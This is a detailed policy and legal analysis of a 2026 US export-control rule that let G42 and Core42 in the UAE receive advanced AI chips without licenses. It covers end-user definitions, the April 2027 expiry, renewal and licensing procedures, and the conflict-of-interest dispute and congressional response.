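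BIS has not used consistent terms either. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that a January 2026 rule requires exporters of chips bound for China to give BIS lists of certain "remote end users" of cloud services. BIS may have needed a separate term because "end user" does not include cloud customers, or a remote end user may be one kind of end user.

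The November 2026 rule supports the narrower meaning. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS created a new license requirement for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely and called it "a logical extension of existing controls." BIS would have had much less need to extend the controls if those customers had already been end users. But Morrison Foerster criticizes the rule for making "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier remote access by such companies, so past practice is still in dispute.

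An ordinary customer that rents time on Core42's machines is probably not an end user. A customer that puts its own servers in Core42's building almost certainly is one, because it has received them. The hard case is a customer that leases a whole cluster for years, has exclusive control of it and decides what runs on it. Core42 would still physically possess the computers, but for most practical purposes they would be the customer's.

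### Four hypothetical shipments

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sends Core42 10,000 GB300 chips in finished racks, and Core42 will use them to train its own language model. The server maker needs no license, because the chips are advanced computing items, Core42 is both the ultimate consignee and the only end user, and there is no sign of a forbidden use. The same would be true for 100,000 chips, and an unlisted freight company can carry the racks from the airport without changing this.

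If the same racks are instead for an unlisted G42 affiliate that will run them for its own business, the server maker needs a license because the affiliate is not approved. Sending the racks to G42 first does not remove that requirement if the plan is to pass them on, since the affiliate is then an end user from the start. If G42 buys the racks for itself and decides a year later to give them to the affiliate, that is an in-country transfer, and G42 has to get the license.

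The case is much harder if the affiliate only owns the data center building and signs for the delivery, while G42 owns the machines and does all the computing. The affiliate is not an end user, because it does not use the chips. It does physically receive them, but an ultimate consignee is defined as the *principal* party that receives the goods. A landlord that accepts a delivery for its tenant looks more like an agent than a principal party, so the shipment is probably license-free. The July rule does not settle the question, and a cautious seller would want a written answer from BIS before shipping.

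In the third case, G42 receives the racks to rent them to an American cloud customer. If the customer is OpenAI, the shipment needs no license on any reading, because both companies are on the list. Anthropic is not on the list, so if it is the customer, the answer depends on whether a cloud customer is an end user. A second reason to think it is not is that the definition covers only a person "abroad", and engineers who log in from San Francisco are not abroad. But an American company that took physical delivery of the racks at its own site in Dubai would be an end user, and it would have to be on the list despite being American.

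The last customer is an online retailer headquartered in China. If it takes possession of the racks, the shipment needs a license, both because the retailer is not on Supplement No. 8 and because the worldwide license requirement for companies headquartered in China applies to it, even if it buys through an Emirati subsidiary.

The July text does not make clear whether a license is needed if the retailer only rents computing time from G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its May 2026 guidance that the strongest chips need a license when they are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. It did not say whether a chip in G42's rack is "for" a company that rents it. The reservation about Part 744 does not resolve this, because the license requirement for those chips has been in paragraph (A), not Part 744, since 2025.

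The server maker could still need a license under the May 2025 policy if it knew that the retailer wanted G42 to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. American citizens who help with such training may also need a license, even if they work for G42. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company had not violated the EAR. None of this would stop a retailer from using G42's chips to recommend shoes. For larger or more general computing work, G42 and its suppliers had no clear limit under the July rule until 19 November, when BIS began to require a license above a set amount of computing power.

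## How the permission expires and how it could be renewed

G42 and Core42's permission began on 10 July 2026 and expires 270 days later, on 6 April 2027. The supplement gives only the expiry date, and the 270-day figure comes from Morrison Foerster.

The Federal Register text gives the deadline as 6 April 2027 in both places where it mentions it, but some law-firm summaries have the date wrong. Skadden gives 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule was published on 14 July, not after it took effect. Morgan Lewis puts the expiry "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be 1 January 2028, but this is plainly a slip because the same sentence counts the 270 days from 10 July. The Federal Register text does not specify an hour, so a permission that expires "on" 6 April could end at the start or end of that day. A cautious seller would treat 5 April as the last day.

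### Would becoming American be enough?

The two passages that mention the deadline differ on what happens if the firms become American. Under Note 2 to paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 8, which is part of the regulations, the authorization "shall automatically expire" on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for a firm that has become American. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the firms will need to apply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, which implies that they can keep their approval without applying if they succeed.

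Under both passages, if the firms stay Emirati, the approval ends unless BIS acts, and the firms have to apply to keep it. The preamble is still loosely worded, because the firms can't be certain to have missed becoming American "on or before" 6 April until that day is over, when they have no approval left to maintain. In practice they would have to apply weeks before they knew whether they needed to.

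Suppose G42 becomes a US company in February 2027, by whatever test BIS uses. Under the preamble's wording it would keep its approval, but under the note it would lose that approval on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. The note should prevail, because the preamble is not part of the regulations. G42 would not automatically join the supplement's class of American companies, because that class is a table of eight names and BIS would have to add G42 to it. The table also covers the eight companies' subsidiaries, so if Microsoft bought control of G42, G42 would probably have a second approval with no expiry date.

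Most of the law firms treat the preamble's condition as if it were part of the note. Morgan Lewis and Skadden both say the authorization expires unless G42 and Core42 become US companies, and Morrison Foerster advises that the two must become "U.S.-headquartered" or apply again. None of these three law firms mentions that the note has no such exception. Baker McKenzie's summary omits the expiry.

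The two passages are compatible if BIS intends to issue a notice once the firms qualify, which is probably what it had in mind. This would also be the most workable arrangement for sellers, because a chip maker can check whether BIS has published a notice but can't easily judge whether G42 has met a test that BIS never defined. However, BIS has not committed to issuing the notice, let alone by a certain date. An American G42 would still be wise to get written confirmation before April, and its suppliers to ask for a copy.

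### What BIS can do by notice

BIS did not specify the content or form of a "subsequent notice." The notice could set a later expiration date, remove the date entirely, or replace the permission with a narrower one, for instance by capping the number of chips or requiring G42 to keep them in its Regulated Technology Environment. The July rule does not guarantee the firms the full 270 days, because BIS can amend its own list at any time and would not need Note 2 to end the permission early.

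BIS might be able to extend G42's permission without a formal amendment, since the note requires only "notice". In May 2025 it used a press release to announce that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But after a similar announcement for G42, the published regulation would still have 6 April as the expiry date, so a seller with a large order would much prefer an amendment in the Federal Register.

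Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue a rule without proposing it first, taking public comments or delaying its effective date. BIS relied on that section for the July rule and has since used it to move a deadline. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension of a rule that would extend the agency's restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. BIS scheduled the extension for publication on 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, and prolonged the suspension only until 10 January 2027.

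BIS can also take comments after a rule is in force. Its November 2026 rule on remote access took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, Morrison Foerster reports. BIS could therefore grant G42 a two-month extension on the last possible day, so G42's suppliers can't infer much if BIS says nothing before then.

As of early December 2026, no known notice had moved the April date. In late August, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the original Note 2, and BIS had added no companies to the list. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes mentions G42, Core42 or the expiry.

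### Applying to stay on the list

To stay on the list without becoming American, G42 and Core42 have to use the same procedure as a newcomer, a request for an advisory opinion under section 748.3(c) of the EAR. BIS accepts these requests by mail, by email or through its website. Each one must include a contact person's name, title, telephone and fax numbers, and a complete address. A company asking about a particular end use or end user must also send:

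- all available information on the parties and the proposed use
- the model number of each item, where appropriate, and its control-list classification, if known
- technical literature detailed enough for BIS to verify the classification.

BIS wrote these instructions for people with questions about the regulations, not for companies seeking approval. Section 748.3 directs applicants for the Validated End User program, and for two lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies, to more specific instructions elsewhere, but it gives no such direction for Supplement No. 8. It also describes advisory opinions as "limited in scope to BIS's interpretation of EAR provisions", and G42 would be asking for a decision rather than an interpretation.

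G42 would therefore have to decide for itself what evidence to send. The obvious candidates are records of where each chip is and who uses it, any audit results, and proof that it met the conditions on the chips the Commerce Department authorized in November 2025.

In the preamble, BIS says it will judge each request for License Exception STA individually on national security and foreign policy grounds, considering how well the applicant can follow the export rules and how well it has followed them so far. The corresponding passage on chips has no criteria. BIS will presumably use the same test for both, since a single decision can cover both. That test is broad enough for BIS to refuse a company with a perfect compliance record because of a dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi.

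The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision and must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, but does not need their consent. The Secretary has 30 days from receipt of the request to decide whether to approve the company for chips, STA or both, so a renewal could in principle give G42 more than it has now. BIS then has 5 days to tell the company and, if it is approved, to "initiate the process" of adding it to the list.

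BIS would have to notify G42 by 6 April 2027, so the Secretary would have to decide by 1 April and the request would have to reach BIS by 2 March. These dates leave no time for publication in the Federal Register. The July rule appeared there four days after BIS released it for public inspection, and the November rule took three. A request in the last week of February would allow for a similar delay, but not for drafting the amendment and clearing it within the government, so January would be much safer.

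A renewal may come late even if the request is filed on time. The supplement does not treat a missed deadline as an approval or extend the existing approval while a request is pending. BIS has 5 days to start the process of amending the list but no deadline for finishing it.

A newcomer can't rely on a favorable letter in the meantime, because license-free treatment is only for companies on the list. G42 and Core42 may be able to, because they are already on it. If BIS told them before 6 April that it had approved their requests, that message might count as "subsequent notice by BIS" and stop the expiry. Sellers would then be relying on a private letter to ship without a license, while the published entry appeared to have expired.

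One or both firms may already have applied. No request had become public by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence that neither has. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists opinions that the agency has chosen to publish because they may be of general interest. BIS has removed identifying details from some of them, and the newest is from September 2023. The first public sign of an approval would probably be an amendment to the supplement.

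### Ordinary licenses as the fallback

If the permission lapses, sellers can apply for individual licenses to ship chips to G42 and Core42, as they did before July. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the government must decide an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days of registering it. The limit is the sum of the time allowed at each stage of the longest possible dispute:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
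|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies make their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency may appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
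| The Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| An agency may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

An undisputed application can finish in the first two stages. If an agency makes no recommendation within its 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. But to be sure of completing all 90 days by 6 April, a seller would need BIS to register the application by 6 January 2027, eight weeks before the last date to request an advisory opinion.

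A decision can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions. It can also stop while American officials check the recipient or seek assurances from a foreign government. An order for tens of thousands of chips could easily involve all of these. If the UAE blocked a check, BIS would consider that in its decision.

BIS also returns applications for transactions that don't need a license, and until 6 April a shipment to G42 normally doesn't need one. A seller applying early could explain that it plans to ship after the permission expires, and BIS might accept that, but Part 750 doesn't address this situation. G42 therefore can't count on having licenses ready the day after its permission ends.

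More people also take part in reviewing a license application. BIS considers the goods, their intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Part 750 lists regional stability controls, which include the chip controls, among the Defense Department's main concerns. Pentagon officials have doubted that G42 was committed to cutting its ties with China. The department can recommend denying a license, with reasons, and take its objection as far as the president. The July rule gives it no such role in decisions about Supplement No. 8, although the Secretary of Commerce may ask for its opinion.

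BIS has not promised G42 or Core42 favorable treatment if they need licenses again. It has made that promise only to the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, and Morgan Lewis points out that BIS would still have to review each transaction involving MGX. The promise covers applications "involving" MGX, so it might also help a G42 order in which MGX took part, but that is a generous reading.

A license also gives G42 less freedom than its place on the list does. It covers only the goods, uses and parties described in the application and any accompanying letters. BIS can add conditions, such as security measures or limits on who may use the chips, and the seller must tell G42 about those that apply to it. BIS can revoke all or part of a license without notice. If the seller obtained the license with a false statement, it is void from the day BIS issued it.

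The licensing process offers more protection against a refusal than Supplement No. 8 does. BIS must send the seller a letter explaining the legal basis for the planned denial and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the considerations behind it. The letter must also set out any changes that would allow BIS to reconsider. The seller has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the seller within 45 days of the letter that it has changed its decision. The seller then has another 45 days to appeal. Supplement No. 8 does not require BIS to give reasons for keeping a company off the list and does not mention an appeal.

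## The dispute over the rule in July 2026

BIS released the rule on Friday, 10 July 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called it "corrupt" the same day. Some of the criticism since then has been about China, and some about the business interests of President Trump's family. The two charges need different evidence, because the motive behind a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is dangerous.

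### The government's case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the rule mainly as recognition of an ally. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), its press release of 10 July, cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, conferred under President Biden in September 2024, and its support for American security interests. That support included help with Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli war against Iran that began in February. BIS added in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role" in the operation, but did not say what it did.

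Emirati officials apparently made a similar case in private. Sheikh Tahnoon and others approached the White House after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarizes. They pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after it became a major defense partner in 2016. If the report is right, the war explains much of the rule's timing, but it has little bearing on whether chips are safe in Abu Dhabi.

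BIS also valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, without giving a source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions $1.4 trillion in investment the UAE announced in 2025, so BIS may have counted pledges along with money already spent.

A more relevant commitment is the UAE's promise, announced by the White House in May 2025, to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. BIS repeated the promise of matching investment in July, The Jerusalem Post reports, but the rule sets no schedule for the investment and no way to measure whether it matches.

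BIS called the UAE a "regional leader" in export controls but did not say how many shipments Emirati officials had stopped or how many smugglers they had prosecuted. It said that it keeps an Export Control Officer presence in the UAE and works with local authorities to prevent illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's new status and its busy ports and airports. BIS therefore accepted that smuggling through the UAE was a risk, but considered it manageable.

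Nvidia and AMD did not respond when Bloomberg asked for comment, but Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, praised the decision. He called the UAE "an exceptional ally" and said it was good policy to make sure countries with American values "remain within our technology ecosystem", according to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. Feldman has an interest in the decision because G42 has invested in Cerebras and sought to buy its chips.

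His argument still has some force, because G42 filled its data centers with Huawei equipment before it turned to American suppliers, which shows that it will buy Chinese technology. But this supports selling chips to G42, which Washington was already doing under license. To justify dropping the license, supporters also need to show that licensing was slow enough to drive a customer away. They can point to the months of deliberation before the November 2025 approval, and Eastland and King also report that licensing delayed joint projects, but neither shows that G42 was about to go back to Huawei.

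### Could the chips help China?

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, wrote on X on 10 July that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China". Chinese users could benefit either by having chips shipped on from the UAE or by renting computing time on chips that stay there.

There is little public evidence that AI chips have gone from the UAE to China. In a 5 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren wrote that the UAE had a long history as a "leading transshipment hub" for technology bound for China and the Middle East, but she did not cite a confirmed case involving AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 19 entries in China, nine in Turkey and one in the UAE, and its summary does not connect the Emirati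 entry with AI chips. The largest recent server-smuggling case that BIS has publicized, an indictment of three people over a scheme worth billions of dollars, involved Southeast Asia.

This record offers only limited reassurance about G42. The first confirmed delivery of advanced Nvidia chips under its 2025 allowance came in May 2026, so by July anyone seeking to divert them had had very little time to do so, and investigators had had very little time to detect it. The older allegation, that G42 technology reached Huawei and helped improve Chinese missiles, concerns other kinds of technology. G42 called it "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

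Renting is harder to detect, and the July rule did less about it. Il Foglio points out that the rule does not stop a foreign client from using the UAE's computing power remotely. Just Security notes that Washington's earlier limits on Chinese remote access were license conditions, so they don't cover chips that arrive without a license. The objection was correct in July, but BIS restricted some of this access in November.

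Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported in late July that the administration had ignored similar warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. Politico relied on three former officials who knew of the staff's reports and two other people, all unnamed. The warnings themselves are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff had evidence about G42 or a more general worry about the UAE. Warren's letter also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted communications showing that China hoped to steal American technology through its relationship with G42. That is evidence of what China wanted, but it does not show that G42 agreed or that China succeeded.

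McGuire was more concerned that every chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American data center can't have. Il Foglio says the full 5-gigawatt campus could hold 2.5 million processors, while Just Security's estimate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts implies 1.75 million. BIS denied that American data centers would suffer, and its best argument is the promise of matching investment. But as long as Nvidia's production is the limit, paying for a second data center in Texas adds to the demand for chips without increasing the supply.

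### The objection to the UAE's new country group

Critics have also objected to the UAE's inclusion in Country Group A:5. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), every other country in the group belongs to at least one of the four multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of goods to control. These are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Warren wrote that the UAE had not tried to join any of them. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

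This is a fair objection to the wider rule, especially for military goods, but it has little to do with G42's chips. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that the country upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports." BIS could have approved G42 without moving the UAE to A:5.

### Less review before shipment, and few people to check afterward

Licensing gave officials a chance to object before chips shipped. Officials disagreed over G42's licenses, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system will leave no room for that debate. Supporters can reply that the debate was the problem, but licensing also produced the security and reporting conditions on G42's earlier chips, and BIS published no substitute for them in the July rule.

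Just Security adds that Washington now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. This could make it harder to protect model weights from theft, because a company that runs a frontier model in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there. Just Security also found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the rule, and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Supporters can cite the May 2025 agreement, in which the White House said the UAE had promised "strong protections" against diversion. The short public framework does not give the details of those protections.

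With no license to review, BIS depends more on inspections and investigations, and its own head says it lacks the staff for them. Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin." Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for these increases:

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
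| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The 25 overseas officials cover the whole world, and neither Kessler's testimony nor the July rule gives the number in the UAE. Kessler had reason to stress the shortage because he was arguing for a larger budget, but he also said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. At the hearing, members of both parties criticized gaps in enforcement, according to Legis1. Republican Bill Huizenga asked about BIS guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through loopholes.

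Kessler also had evidence that BIS now imposes heavier penalties, which rose from a total of $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But fines come after the damage, so the threat of losing future chips is probably more useful against G42. G42 needs years of deliveries to fill a campus of that size, and the April 2027 deadline gives BIS an early opportunity to stop them. The threat works only if BIS finds out about a violation. Nobody has published an audit of G42's security system for American chips, and BIS has not published a count of its inspections in the UAE.

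Supporters can also argue that, if staffing problems are delaying licenses, exempting a well-monitored company could free reviewers for harder cases. On 30 July, Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026) that BIS had reportedly stopped issuing licenses on time. The effect of an exemption would be small, because BIS expected the rule's wider license exceptions to save applicants only about 25 hours of paperwork a year.

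### MGX, World Liberty Financial and the president's family

The conflict-of-interest charge stems from a sentence in the July rule's preamble, where BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, and the Senate Banking Democrats say that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, owns and controls it. BIS gave no specific reason for singling out MGX. One plausible reason is that MGX invests heavily in AI, with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Another is its business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff and Witkoff's sons. Steve Witkoff is now the president's Middle East envoy.

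World Liberty issues the stablecoin USD1, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Some accounts wrongly say that MGX invested the $2 billion in World Liberty itself. A stablecoin issuer can invest the dollars behind its tokens and keep the interest as long as people hold the tokens. In July 2025 Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1. The Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that even a 4% yield would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

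The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 January 2026 that a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon had separately agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for about $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and Witkoff family entities at least $31 million. The Senate Banking Democrats report that two G42 executives, Peng Xiao and the general counsel Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. Warren, citing Trump's financial disclosure, put Trump's own gain from the deal at $263 million.

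The MGX sentence is in the rule itself, and the USD1 payment is well established. The 49% stake and the first payments rest on press reports, which Warren and other Democrats repeat. The claim that any of this money influenced the rule remains an inference. CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal* describes a press investigation that found connections between the May 2025 chip and stablecoin deals but no evidence of an explicit exchange of favors. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that World Liberty had influenced it, although the text of a regulation would be unlikely to show such influence.

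The inference rests mostly on timing and overlap. Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly sought chip approvals in meetings with American officials after he had invested, and he controls both companies that gained from the rule's special treatment. The administration also reportedly went ahead despite its own staff's warnings. Against the inference, the UAE had wanted these chips for years before World Liberty existed, and its help in the Iran war is enough to explain a reward in July 2026. The Saudi company Humain got the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 in November 2025, which suggests that approval did not require a stake in World Liberty, though Saudi Arabia did not get the July upgrade. The public evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest but does not settle whether it changed the decision.

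The replies have been brief. In February 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the response that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and that there are no conflicts. Such a trust can keep the president out of daily management, but his family still gets the profits, and his sons are among World Liberty's founders. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters on 10 July. That day's reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and CNBC include no reply to the charge from MGX, G42 or World Liberty.

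### Core42's reply to the critics

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, answered the critics on 19 July. He called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, according to Combs.

Some of the commentary was inaccurate. Il Foglio wrote in its headline that Trump was lifting a "ban" on chips for the UAE, but the US had only required licenses. Chips had already arrived under those licenses, and the requirement still applies to every Emirati company that is not on BIS's list. Warren wrote in an August letter that G42 gained license-free access to chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". G42's entry on the list covers only advanced computing items. Two House Democrats wrote in August that the UAE's old country groups were subject to American arms embargoes, but the embargoed countries are in group D:5, which did not include the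 UAE.

These corrections don't touch the main criticism, which is that the two firms' permission has no cap and no published security conditions.

The rule's text gives little support to the claim that it strengthens security. G42 and Core42 did not even get the easier access to security equipment that BIS gave the American companies. The claim could still be true because of things outside the rule, such as unpublished Emirati promises or the firms' need to impress BIS before April. But outsiders can't check unpublished promises, and the need to impress BIS would disappear if it removed the deadline.

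### Congress from July to December 2026

On 10 July, in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify before the committee about "this corrupt deal". She also said Congress should not pass any cryptocurrency law that let the president and his family keep profiting from the industry. The same day, Senate Democratic leaders called for committee hearings, which they could not schedule themselves because they were in the minority.

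Kessler was already scheduled to testify in the House four days later. His prepared testimony did not mention the UAE, but Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler said he had not. He did not say whether Lutnick had, according to a letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026).

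In a letter of 5 August, Warren asked Lutnick seven questions. She requested any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence bodies might use G42's chips, and asked whether the Departments of Defense, Energy and State had taken part in the decision. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent six more questions on 19 August and asked for answers by 2 September. They asked whether the White House had requested the upgrade and whether the other departments had approved it. They also requested the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Meeks's committee oversees export controls, so the request suggests that even its senior Democrat did not know what private commitments, if any, the UAE had made.

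All these letters came from Democrats, although Republicans had led the congressional criticism of G42 in 2024. In the autumn the two parties agreed more about Nvidia and China. On 1 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about sales to the company Megaspeed. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold it or what checks Nvidia had made, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Although the inquiry is not about the UAE, it concerns how well a chip seller knows its customers, which matters more when the government no longer reviews each sale.

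Several bills could affect G42 indirectly:

- The GAIN AI Act, from Warren and the Republican Jim Banks, would give American buyers first priority for advanced chips before companies export them to countries of concern. It responds to the shortage that McGuire described. The Senate passed an earlier version in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill.
- The Chip Security Act, from Warren and the Republican Tom Cotton, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require security mechanisms for advanced chips.
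- A licensing bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June 2026 would require a report on how well BIS's rule against chip smuggling works, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

Lawmakers drafted all three before the July rule. Warren's office names the UAE as a country of concern in its description of the first two, but a bill that identified such countries by Country Group D:4 would no longer cover it. Eastland and King report that the White House and the chip industry strongly opposed tighter controls in July. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that many Republicans were signaling support for a stricter law by November. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported on 5 December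 that the two House committees were urging Congress to pass one by the end of the year.

Lutnick has agreed to testify before Congress about how Nvidia's technology reached China despite export controls, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026). Members could also ask him the question about World Liberty that Kessler did not answer.

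## What becoming a US company could mean

BIS used several terms for a company's nationality in the Federal Register text of the July rule, but defined none of them. Microsoft, OpenAI and the other six American firms on the approved list are "U.S.-headquartered", and the investor MGX is "UAE-headquartered". G42 and Core42 are "UAE-based" and have to become "U.S. companies".

Lawyers normally assume that different words in a regulation have different meanings. On that view, G42 would have to do something more than, or different from, moving its headquarters to the United States. But the sentence about G42 is in the preamble, which BIS drafted loosely. The same preamble mentions "U.S. companies" that want a presence in the UAE, where the phrase plainly has its everyday sense. Morrison Foerster treats the two terms as equivalent, while Latham & Watkins repeats "US companies" without explaining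 it.

G42 may know more than the lawyers do about what "U.S. companies" means. The Jerusalem Post summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation about Jonny Gannon, an officer the CIA sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. Through him, Emirati officials learned what changes Washington expected before it would let the company have sensitive technology. American officials could have explained the term to G42 in the same private way, but a chip seller couldn't safely rely on an explanation it had never seen.

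### Four possible tests

The simplest test is where the company is incorporated. The EAR define a "U.S. person" to include any company organized under the law of the United States or one of its states, along with its foreign branches, regardless of who owns the company. BIS wrote that definition for other parts of the regulations, but it is the closest one available.

A foreign subsidiary, unlike a foreign branch, is a separate legal entity from its parent, so Group 42 Holding Ltd would not become a U.S. person by setting up an American subsidiary or even by coming under an American parent. It would have to move its own legal home to the United States. Delaware allows this through a procedure called domestication, in which a foreign company becomes a Delaware company and keeps its assets and contracts, provided the law of its home country permits the move.

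The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses a headquarters test to decide which chip buyers count as Chinese. Under its May 2026 guidance, a company counts if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If BIS also used headquarters to decide who gets a benefit, it would presumably want both G42 and its ultimate parent to be headquartered in the US.

The guidance does not explain how to determine where a company is headquartered. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that, for the purpose of federal lawsuits, a corporation's headquarters is normally the place where its officers direct and coordinate its activities. By that standard, a New York address would not help G42 if Peng Xiao and his deputies kept running the company from Abu Dhabi.

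BIS could model a majority-ownership test on its suspended affiliates rule, under which a company would face the same restrictions as its blacklisted owners if they held 50% or more of it. But "50% or more" works badly as a test of nationality, since a company split equally between American and Emirati owners would belong to both countries. BIS would also have to decide how far to trace the ownership behind each shareholder, since a private equity fund in California may be investing money from Abu Dhabi.

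The best evidence for an ownership test comes from outside the rule. According to Just Security, the Emirati side has reportedly promised to turn G42 into a US company and to give Americans majority ownership. Even this is ambiguous, because majority American ownership could be what would make G42 a US company, or it could be a separate promise.

The last possible meaning is control, in the sense used by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its regulations define control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses that power. Control can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share or a contract.

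Suppose 17 American funds each bought 3% of G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon, its chairman, kept 49%. Americans would own 51% of the company, but he would need only one fund's support to win a vote. G42 would pass the ownership test and probably fail the control test. Under the CFIUS regulations, even a Delaware company is a "foreign person" if foreigners control it. CFIUS normally has no jurisdiction when Americans buy shares in a foreign company, so BIS would have to apply that definition itself.

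The EAR's rules against taking part in foreign boycotts use a more lenient version of the control test. They presume that an American company controls a foreign one if it has more than half the votes, or at least 25% when nobody else has as much. Microsoft could in theory meet that standard without buying a majority of G42, but only if Sheikh Tahnoon's holding shrank below Microsoft's.

G42's dealings with Cerebras show that a large enough customer has influence over a company, whatever its stake. In 2021 G42 acquired 1% of Cerebras for $40 million through an affiliate, and ties to G42 later delayed the chip company's stock-market listing, Semafor reports. By 2023 G42 was providing 83% of Cerebras's revenue, and in 2024 it paid $300 million in advance for equipment, according to Al Bayan's *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026). If Americans bought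 most of G42, Emirati state bodies could similarly keep their influence as its customers, lenders and landlords.

### Who owns and controls G42

G42's known shareholders are Sheikh Tahnoon, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, which has held a minority stake since 2024. Their percentages are not public, but Microsoft and Silver Lake presumably hold less than half between them, since G42 would otherwise already be majority American-owned.

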